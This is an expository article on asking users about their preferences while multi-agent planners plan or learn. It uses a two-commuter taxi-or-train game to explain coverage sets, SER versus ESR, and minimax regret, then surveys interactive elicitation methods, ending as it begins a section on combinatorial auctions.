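# Asking agents about their preferences while a multi-agent system plans or learns

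## The problem: choosing a joint plan before preferences are known

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, usually computer programs or robots, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Each agent serves a user, a person or organisation with preferences about outcomes. Examples include the signals at neighbouring road junctions and the turbines of a wind farm. Most of these systems have several objectives, which can conflict. A wind farm's operator, for instance, wants a lot of power but little wear on the machinery. How much wear the operator will accept for a given amount of power depends on the operator's preferences, which data about the wind can't determine.

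Software that plans for a group of users needs to know their preferences before it can settle on a plan, but it often has to start planning without them. Preference elicitation means asking users questions to learn their preferences. The questions can come before, during or after planning. Asking during planning can save work, because an early answer can rule out plans that the user would never choose before the software develops them. Researchers have built methods that ask during planning for a single decision maker since the early 1970s, but there are far fewer for several users who may disagree.

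### Two commuters

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, opens with a small game. Two commuters, X and Y, make the same trip, and each chooses a taxi or the train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes. If both choose it, they share one and pay 10 each. A train ticket costs 5, with no discount for pairs, and the journey takes 30 minutes.

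| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| X takes the taxi | X: cost 10, 10 min; Y: cost 10, 10 min | X: cost 20, 10 min; Y: cost 5, 30 min |
| X takes the train | X: cost 5, 30 min; Y: cost 20, 10 min | X: cost 5, 30 min; Y: cost 5, 30 min |

The objectives are cost and time. A value vector lists how well a plan does on each objective. The shared taxi gives each commuter the vector (−10, −10), where the values are negative because lower cost and time are better. A joint policy specifies how every agent acts. In this game, it is one of four possible pairs of choices. In a larger problem, it specifies what each agent does in every situation it might meet, and the value vector holds the expected total for each objective.

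A utility function turns a value vector into one number: how good the result is for a user. The simplest kind is linear. Put a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on cost and the rest on time:

$$u = -\,w \cdot \text{cost} \;-\; (1-w)\cdot \text{time}$$

The shared taxi then has utility −10 whatever *w* is, a lone taxi has −(10 + 10*w*), and the train has −(30 − 25*w*). The train beats a lone taxi when *w* > 4/7 (about 0.57) and a shared taxi when *w* > 0.8. The train costs 5 units less than a shared taxi but takes 20 minutes longer, so a user prefers it to sharing only if they would give up more than four minutes to save one unit of money.

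### Why the weight is so often missing

If the commuters could state *w*, the planner would need no further questions. Sometimes they can't because the weight depends on facts that aren't known yet. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of objectives that correspond to goods on an open market, where prices may change before a long computation ends. In other cases the user has preferences but can't express them as a formula. Few patients choosing a treatment for a serious illness could say in advance how much more nausea they would accept for a given increase in the chance of a cure. Preferences also change. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a submarine can take more than ten years to build, while a government's priorities for military purchasing may not outlast the next election.

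Even a user who is willing to give a weight may give the wrong one. Ceyhan (2026), writing from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, observes in *ParetoChat* that weights are hard to interpret because they depend on the scales and units of the objectives. In the commuter game, measuring time in hours instead of minutes lowers the weight on cost above which the train beats a shared taxi from 0.8 to 1/16, even though the journey and the commuter are the same. Somebody who says "cost matters about half" has therefore asked for the taxi if time is measured in minutes, but the train if it is measured in hours.

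Engineers usually work around this by guessing a formula, running the planner, looking at the result and adjusting the formula. Hayes and colleagues object that this tries only a few of the possible formulas, so an acceptable result may still be far from the best one. They also object that it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that others should make, such as a government managing a reservoir. In the journal version of the guide, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) add that the discarded runs use computation that research papers seldom report.

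### Keeping every plan that might turn out best

A planner that doesn't know the utility function can keep a candidate set of the joint policies that could still be chosen, given what it does know. Suppose one employer pays for both commuters and judges the result by the average per commuter. Sharing a taxi gives (−10, −10), and both taking the train gives (−5, −30). If one takes a taxi and the other takes the train, the average is (−12.5, −20). The planner can drop this plan from the set because it is worse than the shared taxi on both objectives.

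The planner can drop that last plan by assuming only that utility never falls when a plan improves on one objective and gets no worse on the others. The plans that this assumption doesn't rule out form the Pareto front. For each of them, no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Now suppose the two can also book a minibus together, which costs 8 each and takes 22 minutes. This option is not in the original game. The minibus costs more than the train but is faster, and costs less than the taxi but is slower, so it joins the Pareto front, which now has three members. Yet it is not the best option under any linear utility function. Its utility is −(22 − 14*w*), and for every *w* either the taxi or the train has a higher utility. At *w* = 0.8, where the taxi and the train tie at −10, the minibus has a utility of −10.8.

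This is the difference between the Pareto front and a convex coverage set. A coverage set is a set of policies holding at least one best policy for every utility function still considered possible. In symbols, if Π is the set of all allowed policies, *U* the set of possible utility functions and **V**<sup>π</sup> the value vector of policy π, then *C* is a coverage set when

$$\max_{\pi \in C} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

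A convex coverage set is a coverage set for the case where *U* contains all the linear functions and no others. The planner starts with five joint policies, the original four and the minibus. It keeps three if all that is known is that less cost and less time are better, and only two, the taxi and the train, if utility is also known to be linear.

The planner can settle the choice by asking the employer which is better, 10 minutes at a cost of 10 (the taxi) or 30 minutes at a cost of 5 (the train). If the answer is the taxi, then *w* is at most 0.8 and the planner can stop all work on train plans. If the answer is the train, it can stop work on taxis. This is a comparison query, a question about which of two value vectors or outcomes is better. The choice of pair matters a good deal. If the planner had asked about a lone taxi and the train, the answer "train" would have shown only that *w*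 is at least 4/7, which rules out neither candidate. A planner can also stop before only one candidate is left if its max regret is small, meaning that its current choice would be at most slightly worse than the best one under any utility function still possible.

None of this saves anything worthwhile with five policies, but the savings grow with the size of the problem. Twenty commuters with two options each have 2<sup>20</sup> joint choices, over a million, for a single day. The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues reports that Pareto coverage sets typically grow much faster with the number of agents than convex coverage sets do, so it helps to learn the shape of the utility function early.

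### Average results and single results

The argument against the minibus assumed linear utility. An employer might instead require that the cost per head not exceed 8 and, within that limit, prefer faster plans. If the utility of a plan within the limit is minus its time, and the utility of any plan over the limit is −60, then the minibus scores −22, the train −30 and the taxi −60. A planner that assumed linear utility would have discarded the best plan.

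The commuters could instead share a taxi on a random 60% of days and take the train on the other 40%, for an average cost of 8 and an average time of 18 minutes. Whether this mixture is better than the minibus depends on when the employer applies the rule. If the employer checks the monthly average, the mixture stays within the limit, scores −18 and beats the minibus. If the employer checks every trip, the mixture breaks the limit on 60% of days and scores 0.6 × (−60) + 0.4 × (−30) = −48, which is much worse than the minibus.

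The first way of scoring, scalarised expected returns (SER), takes the utility of a policy's average result. The second, expected scalarised returns (ESR), takes the average utility of its individual results. The two always agree when utility is linear, but they can rank policies in opposite orders when it is not, as they do here. The right one depends on the user's situation. Hayes and colleagues say SER suits a commuter whose employer tolerates some late days if others are early, while ESR suits one who is fined for each late arrival.

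The choice also affects how many plans the planner has to keep. If the planner may randomise between policies and the user judges averages, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best policy for every utility function, linear or not, that satisfies the "more is never worse" assumption. For example, the taxi–train mixture beats the minibus on average time at the same average cost. If the user judges single trips, a convex coverage set no longer guarantees a best policy in this way.

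### One utility function or several

So far, one employer has judged the whole group's result using a single utility function. This is called team utility, and deciding what to keep works as it does in a problem with a single decision maker. In the original game, each commuter has a separate utility function, which is called individual utility. It can arise even when everybody gets the same result. Rădulescu and colleagues describe friends who send agents to choose a shared holiday, and who will all get the same beach and museums but value them differently. The problem is even harder when the results also differ, as they do for the commuters.

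The planner can't prune plans as easily under individual utility. Under team utility, it dropped the plan in which X takes a taxi and Y takes the train, because sharing a taxi was better on both objectives. Under individual utility, sharing is still better on both for X, but Y pays less on the train than in a shared taxi, so the planner can't discard the plan. The users might even end up following it. If X has *w* = 0.3 and Y has *w* = 0.9, the taxi is better for X and the train is better for Y, whatever the other does. The survey treats extending coverage sets to individual rewards as an open question.

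The definition of a solution also changes. A common standard is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own user's utility by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The taxi-and-train plan just described is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose both commuters have *w* = 0.7. Sharing a taxi is an equilibrium, since switching to the train would lower a commuter's utility from −10 to −12.5. Both taking the train is also an equilibrium, since switching to a taxi alone would lower it from −12.5 to −17. Both users prefer the shared taxi, but if the joint plan is for both to take the train, neither agent can reach the shared taxi by changing only its own policy.

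Under team utility, learning that *w* is 0.7 is enough to determine the plan, but under individual utility the planner can know both weights exactly and still have two stable plans to choose between. So besides answering questions, the agents need a way to coordinate or negotiate. Uncertainty about the weights also makes the set of equilibria uncertain.

When utility is non-linear, switching between ESR and SER can radically change which equilibria a game has, and under SER there may be none, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) show in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*. An ordinary finite game always has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) recounts that this guarantee fails when players judge value vectors by SER with a non-linear utility function.

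### Before, after or during

Asking before planning takes the least computation, at least in principle, because the planner gets a formula that combines the objectives into one and solves a single problem. But users have to state trade-offs without having seen what is achievable, and if they get them wrong, the computation starts again. Hayes and colleagues also note that applying a non-linear formula in advance can make the problem intractable.

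When the system asks after planning, the planner computes a whole coverage set and the user chooses only among real options. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach with the city of Amsterdam. A traffic simulator tested 256 signal settings for one busy area, ten runs each, and scored them on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths. Removing settings that others beat across the board left 75. Two of the city's experts then found a setting they were happy with after 20 and 22 pairwise questions, or 8 and 12 rounds of ranking, in about two to six minutes per session. This took the experts very little effort, but the simulator had to run 2,560 times before they were asked anything. Some applications don't allow time for that much computation. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic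 Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) considers radiation treatment for cervical cancer, where filling in the range of possible plans can take hours and the patient is under anaesthesia.

Asking during planning aims to reduce both burdens. Each answer narrows the region the planner still has to search, and users learn what is possible by seeing actual options as they go. But users must be available while the computation runs, and they must give consistent answers in whatever form the method requires. Ceyhan thinks giving such answers is still too technical for many business users.

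Questions and computation also compete for the same budget. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) presents an optimiser that has 500 units to spend and chooses at every step between testing another design (5 units) and asking the user a question (1 unit or slightly more). On the hardest test problem, it ended with a utility loss of 2.82, compared with 3.77 for a version that asked no questions and 3.90 for versions limited to a single type of question. On the harder problems, those single-type versions asked 347 to 400 questions where the optimiser asked about 36, so it seems quite possible to ask too many. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only five runs per problem, with a spread of about 1.4 on the hardest one, and the users were simulated and had linear utility. On the easiest problems, asking made almost no difference.

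Rădulescu and colleagues suspected in 2019 that asking about preferences during planning would become important when agents have separate rewards and separate users, because the set of viable joint policies is otherwise too large to choose from or negotiate over. They knew of no work in which agents negotiated while still planning or learning.

### Kinds of question, and wrong answers

A comparison is the simplest question and reveals the least. In the commuter game, it shows only whether *w* is above or below one threshold. A ranking of the shared taxi, the lone taxi and the train shows whether *w* is below 4/7, between 4/7 and 0.8, or above 0.8. A numerical question can determine *w* exactly. For example, if a user says that a train fare of 2 would make the train exactly as good as the shared taxi, then *w* = 5/7. The last common type of answer is a bound, such as "no more than 8 per head",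 which rules out the taxi without mentioning weights. In the work of Chen and colleagues, clinicians answer by adjusting two kinds of bounds, a target they hope to reach (over 95% of the tumour covered) and a limit they won't cross (under 601 centigrays to the bladder).

Richer questions take more effort, though perhaps less than one would expect. Zintgraf and colleagues chose comparisons and rankings over scores because people find it unnatural to express preferences as numbers, and their scores drift with mood. In their study of 50 online participants, people completed about 15 comparisons in a minute, compared with 8 to 10 rounds of ranking or sorting into groups, but they still liked ranking best. In tests with simulated users, ranking had clearly outperformed comparisons, but with real people all three types of question led to similar results. Burnat cites an experiment in which 83 roofing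 professionals needed only about 15% more time and effort to adjust a number until two options were equally good than to compare the options.

All of this assumes that users answer correctly, and they don't always. The standard model of their mistakes goes back to Bradley and Terry. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, set out its usual modern form, in which the probability that a user picks A over B depends only on the difference in utility and a noise level σ:

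$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))/\sigma}}$$

The formula follows if the user perceives each option's true utility plus an independent random error, drawn from a particular bell-like curve, and picks the option that seems better. The mistakes disappear as σ shrinks towards zero, and the answers approach 50/50 chance as it grows. For plans with uncertain results, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) puts each plan's expected utility into the same formula, which fits a user who judges by ESR.

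Errors are therefore more likely when two options are close in utility. Suppose σ is 2.5 and a commuter is asked to choose between the shared taxi and the train. With *w* = 0.2, the taxi's utility is higher by 15, and the commuter picks it 99.8% of the time. With *w* = 0.7, the difference is 2.5, and the commuter picks the taxi 73% of the time. With *w* = 0.78, just below the threshold, the commuter picks the taxi only 55% of the time, but choosing the train loses only half a unit of utility.

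But a planner that accounts for noisy answers has to shift probabilities among the candidates instead of ruling some out after one answer. Suppose it starts with even odds that *w* is 0.7 or 0.9. One answer of "taxi" raises the odds on 0.7 to about 2.7 to 1, and a second raises them to about 7.4 to 1. That calculation treats the two errors as independent, but a user who misread the question once may well misread it the same way again.

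## Asking one decision maker during planning (1970s to 2011)

The first methods for asking during planning came from management science. In 1972 Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg published one and applied it to running an academic department. The computer proposes a plan, and the user says how much of one objective they would give up to get a little more of another. The computer uses these rates as temporary weights to work out how the plan should change, then shows the user several plans that move progressively further in that direction. The user picks one, and the cycle repeats from that plan.

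Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, required less of the user, who only had to say yes or no to proposed trade-offs. Their method assumes that the user's utility function is linear, or at least concave (further gains on an objective are worth no more than earlier ones), but that the user can't write it down. The computer solves the problem with trial weights and asks whether the user would accept any of the trades that lead from the resulting plan to neighbouring ones. It then discards the weights that contradict the answers and solves the problem again using some of the remaining weights.

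### Cutting down the possible weights

Take three plans scored on two objectives, where more is better: A = (10, 0), B = (6, 6) and C = (0, 10). With weight *w* on the first objective and the rest on the second, their utilities are 10*w*, 6 and 10(1 − *w*). If the computer starts at *w* = 0.5, it proposes B. Moving from B to A would gain 4 on the first objective and lose 6 on the second. If the user turns that trade down, then

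$$4w - 6(1-w) \le 0, \quad \text{so} \quad w \le 0.6$$

If the user also refuses to move from B to C, the same arithmetic gives *w* ≥ 0.4. B is now the best plan for every remaining value of *w*, from 0.4 to 0.6, so the computer can stop without finding the exact value. If the user had accepted the move to A, *w* would be at least 0.6 and A would be the best plan.

With more objectives, each answer does the same thing. If the user prefers value vector **a** to value vector **b**, the weights must satisfy

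$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i) \ge 0$$

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line. The remaining region always has straight sides and no dents, which makes it easy to compute with.

The cuts are valid only if utility is linear. Suppose a user judges each plan by its weaker objective. This user prefers B to A, which implies *w* ≤ 0.6, and prefers (3, 5) to (1, 9), which implies *w* ≥ 2/3. No weight fits both answers, even though the user has made no mistake. In 1983 Zionts and Wallenius extended their method to a class of non-linear functions in *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method*. A further extension, *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, notes that constraints on the weights only approximate such a function, so they come to conflict as the user answers more questions, and some have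 to be dropped.

### The highest average gain

These methods ask the user about plans that neighbour the current one. This works when there are few neighbours, but on a large problem the user will tire long before the questions run out, so a method needs a way to choose the question most worth asking.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied adaptive utility elicitation to women's decisions about prenatal tests. The two tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the better choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask each woman to value. Each outcome combined the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew and whether she later had another pregnancy. Doctors had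 often used one utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

Chajewska and colleagues start from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. A plan's expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, so the best plan under this uncertainty is just the best plan for the average utility function. The computer then asks the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI), meaning the average gain in decision quality from hearing the answer:

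$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid r] \;-\; \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x)]$$

Here *x* is a plan and *r* is a possible answer to question *q*. The sum is the expected utility of the best plan after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The last term is the expected utility of the best plan now. A question that can't change the choice of plan has a value of zero, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the user.

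Each question offers a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. The answer shows whether the utility of the certain outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above or below *p*. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable *p* lies at a point where two plans tie, so the computer only has to check a short list of values. It updates its distribution over utilities after each answer and stops when the expected loss from recommending the current best plan falls below a threshold.

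They tested this on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, using four fifths of them to estimate the distribution and the rest to answer the questions. With a loose threshold, the method needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 in utility. With a stricter one, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. Some women lost much more than average, up to 0.28 at the loose threshold. The questions were also easy, because *p* was on average 0.21 away from the woman's indifference point, which would make mistakes less likely.

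A planner that evaluates questions one at a time can miss a useful series of questions, as Boutilier (2002) shows with an example in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring ones (utility about 0.95) and cares little for the other four (about 0.05), but the planner doesn't know which two. It can choose a coin toss between any two neighbours or a safe seventh outcome with a utility of about 0.75. Before any questions, each coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.35. If the planner asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, the other loved outcome could be on either side, so the best coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.725, still below 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has an EVOI of zero and the planner asks nothing. Yet two or three questions would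 identify the pair and raise the utility to about 0.95, and Boutilier deducts only 0.02 per question.

Boutilier's remedy treats the questioning itself as a planning problem, in which the hidden state is the user's utility function and each step is either another question or the final decision. It can also include a penalty for each question and a known rate of wrong answers. The drawback is computation time, since a problem with only four outcomes took over three hours of preparation, though choosing a question afterwards took hundredths of a second. The program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributed to crude approximations.

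Choosing questions carefully may help little when the goal is to learn the whole utility function. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) tried to do this by asking about the pairs whose difference in utility was most uncertain. On nine simulated users, this did only slightly better than asking about random pairs in most cases, and it did worse on three of the four linear utility functions. The method in the prenatal example needed fewer questions because it ignored whatever didn't affect the decision.

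### The smallest worst-case loss

All of this needs a probability distribution to start from, and often nobody has one. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, keep only the set *U* of utility functions that fit the answers so far. They imagine an adversary who picks the user's utility function from that set so as to make the planner's choice look as bad as possible. The max regret of plan *x* is the loss this adversary can cause, and the planner chooses the plan with the smallest one:

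$$\text{MR}(x) = \max_{u \in U}\, \max_{x'}\, [u(x') - u(x)], \qquad \text{MMR} = \min_{x}\, \text{MR}(x)$$

MMR is the minimax regret. Among the three plans above, A could lose 10 to C if *w* = 0, and C could also lose 10. B could lose at most 4, either to A when *w* = 1 or to C when *w* = 0. So before asking any questions, the planner should choose B, which is guaranteed to be at most 4 worse than the best plan. The two answers in favour of B rule out all the weights under which B loses anything, so its max regret falls to 0.

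A good question by this standard is one that leaves a small minimax regret even after the less helpful answer. Suppose that *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then the possible first questions compare as follows (asking "B or C?" is the mirror image of asking "A or B?"):

| | "A or B?" | "A or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of information | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Minimax regret after the less helpful answer | 2 | 1 |
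| Average number of questions needed to prove a plan best | 1.6 | 2 |

A planner that can ask only one question should ask "A or C?", whether it is optimizing for the average or the worst case. A planner that needs a proof should start with "A or B?", because the answer "A" completes the proof, while "A or C?" always requires a second question.

The two approaches can also stop asking questions at different points. Suppose the user has answered "A" to "A or C?", so *w* is at least 0.5. On average, A is now worth 7.5 and B is worth 6. Asking "A or B?" would change the choice only if *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, and would improve the expected result by just 0.1. If the burden of answering outweighs that gain, a planner using probabilities will recommend A and stop. But A could still be worse than B by 1, so a planner required to keep max regret below 1 must ask more questions.

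Minimax regret's guarantee holds for every user, including unusual ones, and nobody has to defend a choice of probabilities. But the planner may ask questions just to rule out a utility function that hardly anybody has, and the guarantee depends on correct answers. If a user with *w* = 0.55 picks A over B by mistake, the planner concludes that A has a max regret of 0, when A actually loses 0.5. A planner that uses probabilities copes better with such mistakes because it rules nothing out for good.

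Boutilier and colleagues applied minimax regret to problems such as configuring a product, where a customer chooses a combination of features and some combinations are impossible. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so they assumed that utility is a sum of parts that each depend on a few features. If twenty yes-or-no features are arranged in a row and each part covers one neighbouring pair, there are 19 parts with four values each, so 76 numbers describe the whole utility function.

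They then compared several rules for choosing questions. One halves the largest gap by finding the number with the widest range of possible values and asking whether the true value is above the midpoint. This rule has the best theoretical guarantee, but it also asks about features that have no bearing on the choice. Another rule, called current solution, asks only about the numbers that matter to the plan with the smallest max regret and to the adversary's preferred alternative. It worked much better in practice. Researchers have since used minimax regret to choose which questions to ask voters.

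### Policies for tasks with many steps

The plans so far have been single choices, but many tasks take many steps, and what happens at each one depends partly on chance. For example, a system might help a person with dementia wash their hands. If the person stops halfway, the system can wait, give a gentle prompt, give a more intrusive one or call a caregiver. An intrusive prompt is more likely to work, but it takes away some of the person's independence, so the right choice depends on how bad that loss is compared with a delay.

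A Markov decision process is the standard model for such tasks. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. Later rewards count for less than early ones. A policy says what to do in each state, and its value is

$$V = \sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

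where *f*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy is expected to take action *a* in state *s*, with later times again counting for less. The probabilities determine **f** for every policy. Value is therefore linear in the rewards, just as utility was linear in the weights.

In a series of papers from 2009 to 2011, Regan and Boutilier studied the case in which the probabilities are known but the rewards are not. (Later methods learn both at once.) As Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, set it out, the planner knows only that **r** lies in a region *R* bounded by linear inequalities, and each answer adds another inequality. The planner looks for the policy with the smallest max regret:

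$$\min_{\mathbf{f}}\; \max_{\mathbf{r}\in R}\; \max_{\mathbf{g}}\; (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r})$$

This is much harder than with three plans, where the planner can compare every pair. A process with only seven states and five actions has 5<sup>7</sup>, or 78,125, policies that take a fixed action in each state. Even for one policy **f**, the planner has to find the worst rewards **r** and the best alternative policy **g** at the same time. Because **g** · **r** is a product of two unknowns, a single ordinary linear program can't solve the problem. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret here is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

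Regan and Boutilier get round much of the difficulty by looking only at non-dominated policies. They call a policy non-dominated if it is the best one for at least one reward function in *R*. This is a stricter test than being on the Pareto front, and the minibus in the commuter game would fail it. All the non-dominated policies together form a coverage set. The adversary's alternative must be one of them, since the adversary always picks a policy that is best for the chosen rewards. Given the list of non-dominated policies, the computation goes like this:

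1. Find the policy with the smallest max regret against a short list of alternatives, each paired with a reward function.
2. For each non-dominated policy, solve a small linear program to find the rewards under which it beats the chosen policy by most.
3. Add the worst alternative found to the short list and start again. Stop when no alternative does more damage than those already on the list.

On random problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as their earlier method, which did not use the list. Building the list takes the most computation. Their algorithm takes a policy it has already found and changes its action in one state. If the changed policy would do better than every policy on the list under some possible rewards, the algorithm computes the best policy for those rewards and adds it to the list.

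The number of non-dominated policies depends mostly on how many separate numbers make up the reward function. With two sources of reward, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of these policies only from 3.5 to 11. But when Regan and Boutilier kept 64 states and varied the number of unknown rewards, the average rose from 2 policies with two unknowns to 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. Finding all the policies with eight unknowns took about 22 hours. So it is easier to plan for a large environment than for a user with many separate concerns.

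A small part of the list is nearly as good as the whole list. In problems with 256 states and six unknown rewards, the first 500 policies gave a minimax regret within 2% of the exact figure. The computer found those 500 in under two hours, before any questioning began, and could then compute the regret in less than half a second. If the best policy on the short list is never more than ε worse than the true best policy, whatever the rewards, then the chosen policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible.

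*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) updates the list between questions. Each answer shrinks *R*, and some policies on the list are then no longer best for any remaining rewards. The computer replaces them with new policies, chosen for the rewards where the list falls furthest short of the best achievable value. The list stays short enough for the computer to respond quickly, while covering the remaining rewards more and more closely.

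They tested this on a version of the dementia example with 14 steps, six possible interventions besides waiting, and 12 unknown reward values. Each question asked whether one reward was above a certain value. The list was kept to fewer than 5% of the non-dominated policies so that computing the regret took no more than a second, and the computer had ten seconds to update the list while it waited for each answer. With updating, it took about 12 questions to bring the guaranteed max regret down to 20% of its starting level, and about 60 to find the optimal policy. With a fixed list, it took almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and after about 40 the regret stayed at around 18% because the list lacked the policies needed to lower it further.

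That is good evidence for asking and planning together, at least when the reward function has only a dozen parts. It is weaker evidence on whether a caregiver could answer the questions. Few people can say whether the penalty for an intrusive prompt is above 3.7 on some scale, and an experiment that assumes correct answers can't show how much harm wrong ones would do.

### Questions in the middle of a search

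In some later methods, the decision maker makes comparisons instead, and the planning algorithm determines when one is needed. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) modifies value iteration, a standard algorithm that improves its estimate of each state's value by repeatedly comparing the available actions. The planner is given the order of the rewards but not their sizes. A tutor says which of two sequences of rewards is better, and the answers narrow down the possible reward functions during the search for a policy.

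In combinatorial problems, a plan consists of many parts, so the planner can choose what to ask about. Suppose an engineer must connect a set of sites, and each possible link is rated on several criteria. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the sites without any loops. If the planner knows how much weight the engineer gives each criterion, Prim's algorithm finds the best tree by starting at one site and repeatedly adding the best link from the connected sites to a new one. Benabbou and Perny made this algorithm interactive in 2015. In their version, the planner asks the engineer to compare links whenever the answers so far don't settle which link is best.

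Benabbou and Lust (2019), in *An Interactive Polyhedral Approach for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Incomplete Preference Information*, ask about complete trees instead. Their example has five sites, seven possible links and three costs, with unknown weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> that add up to 1. The possible weights form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one cost. The computer starts by finding the cheapest tree at each corner. These trees cost (15, 17, 14), (23, 8, 16) and (17, 16, 11), and the minimax regret is 8. It asks the user to compare two of them. Say the user prefers (23, 8, 16) to (15, 17, 14). Since lower costs are better, that means

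$$8w_1 - 9w_2 + 2w_3 \le 0$$

This cuts off part of the triangle and creates new corners. When the computer solves the problem at these corners, it finds a new tree with costs (19, 9, 14), and the minimax regret drops to 1.18. The user then prefers (17, 16, 11) to (23, 8, 16), and after that (19, 9, 14) to (17, 16, 11). The remaining region has four corners, and (19, 9, 14) has the lowest weighted cost at all of them. Any other weights in the region are a mixture of the corners, and cost is linear in the weights, so this tree has the lowest cost everywhere in the region. The user's exact weights remain unknown, as with plan B.

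The computer solved 13 ordinary problems with known weights and asked three questions, without ever listing all the possible trees. It used each answer to choose where to search next, and each round of solving produced better candidates to ask about.

On larger random networks with simulated users, asking about complete trees took fewer questions than asking about links. With 100 sites and six costs, it took 49 questions on average to prove that a tree was the best, compared with 94 for the best version of the link-by-link method. With two costs, the figures were about 9 and 14. One likely reason is that a user's preference between two links may not affect the final tree. In the six-cost case, the computer had already found the best tree after about 39 questions and needed the rest to prove it was the best. When Benabbou and Lust accepted a possible error of 10%, the computer never needed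 more than 20 questions on average. However, when users answered only a handful of questions, asking about links gave smaller errors.

Benabbou and Lust also tried three ways of choosing which two trees to compare. On the largest networks, asking about the pair furthest apart in cost took 49 questions, and picking two candidates at random took 52. The current solution rule, which had done well for Boutilier and colleagues, took 76. The three performed almost equally for the first 20 questions, but the current solution rule fell behind after about 30. Benabbou and Lust think this is because the planner's current best tree often stays the same from one question to the next, so the planner keeps asking about a tree it already has a lot of information on. Every candidate is already the best tree for some weights the user might have, which helps explain why random choice did well.

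Solving the problem at every corner becomes slow when each solution takes longer to find. Benabbou and Lust also tested the method on tours of 100 cities with six costs. It needed about 42 questions but had to solve over 1,000 separate routing problems, which took almost ten minutes in total, or about 14 seconds per question. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, so the method can't guarantee a reasonable wait. The link-by-link method guarantees that both its running time and its number of questions stay reasonable.

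## Asking many agents for one outcome: auctions and votes (2001 to 2025)

In the methods so far, one decision maker answers all the questions. When several users share an outcome, one user's answer can also make it unnecessary to ask another. Much of the work on this is about auctions and votes, where a fixed rule combines everyone's preferences into one result.

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on bundles of items as well as single items. A bidder may want two radio licences for neighbouring regions far more than either one alone, or may have no use for a second licence. With *m* items there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 bundles, so a bidder who describes their preferences in full has to value 1,023 bundles for ten items and over a billion for thirty. The auctioneer wants the efficient allocation, the one with the highest total value to the bidders.

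In the commuter game, the planner couldn't discard a plan that was worse for one user but better for the other. An auctioneer measures bidders' gains in money, so it can discard any allocation whose total is too low, often without knowing every value. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) compare the auctioneer's task with that of programs that learn a concept by asking questions. They point out that the auctioneer aims more to find the best way of dividing the goods than to learn each bidder's preferences.

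### Ruling out allocations

Conen and Sandholm (2001), in *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, proposed a program, the elicitor, that asks bidders one question at a time. Hudson and Sandholm, in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, built and tested it. It works like this:

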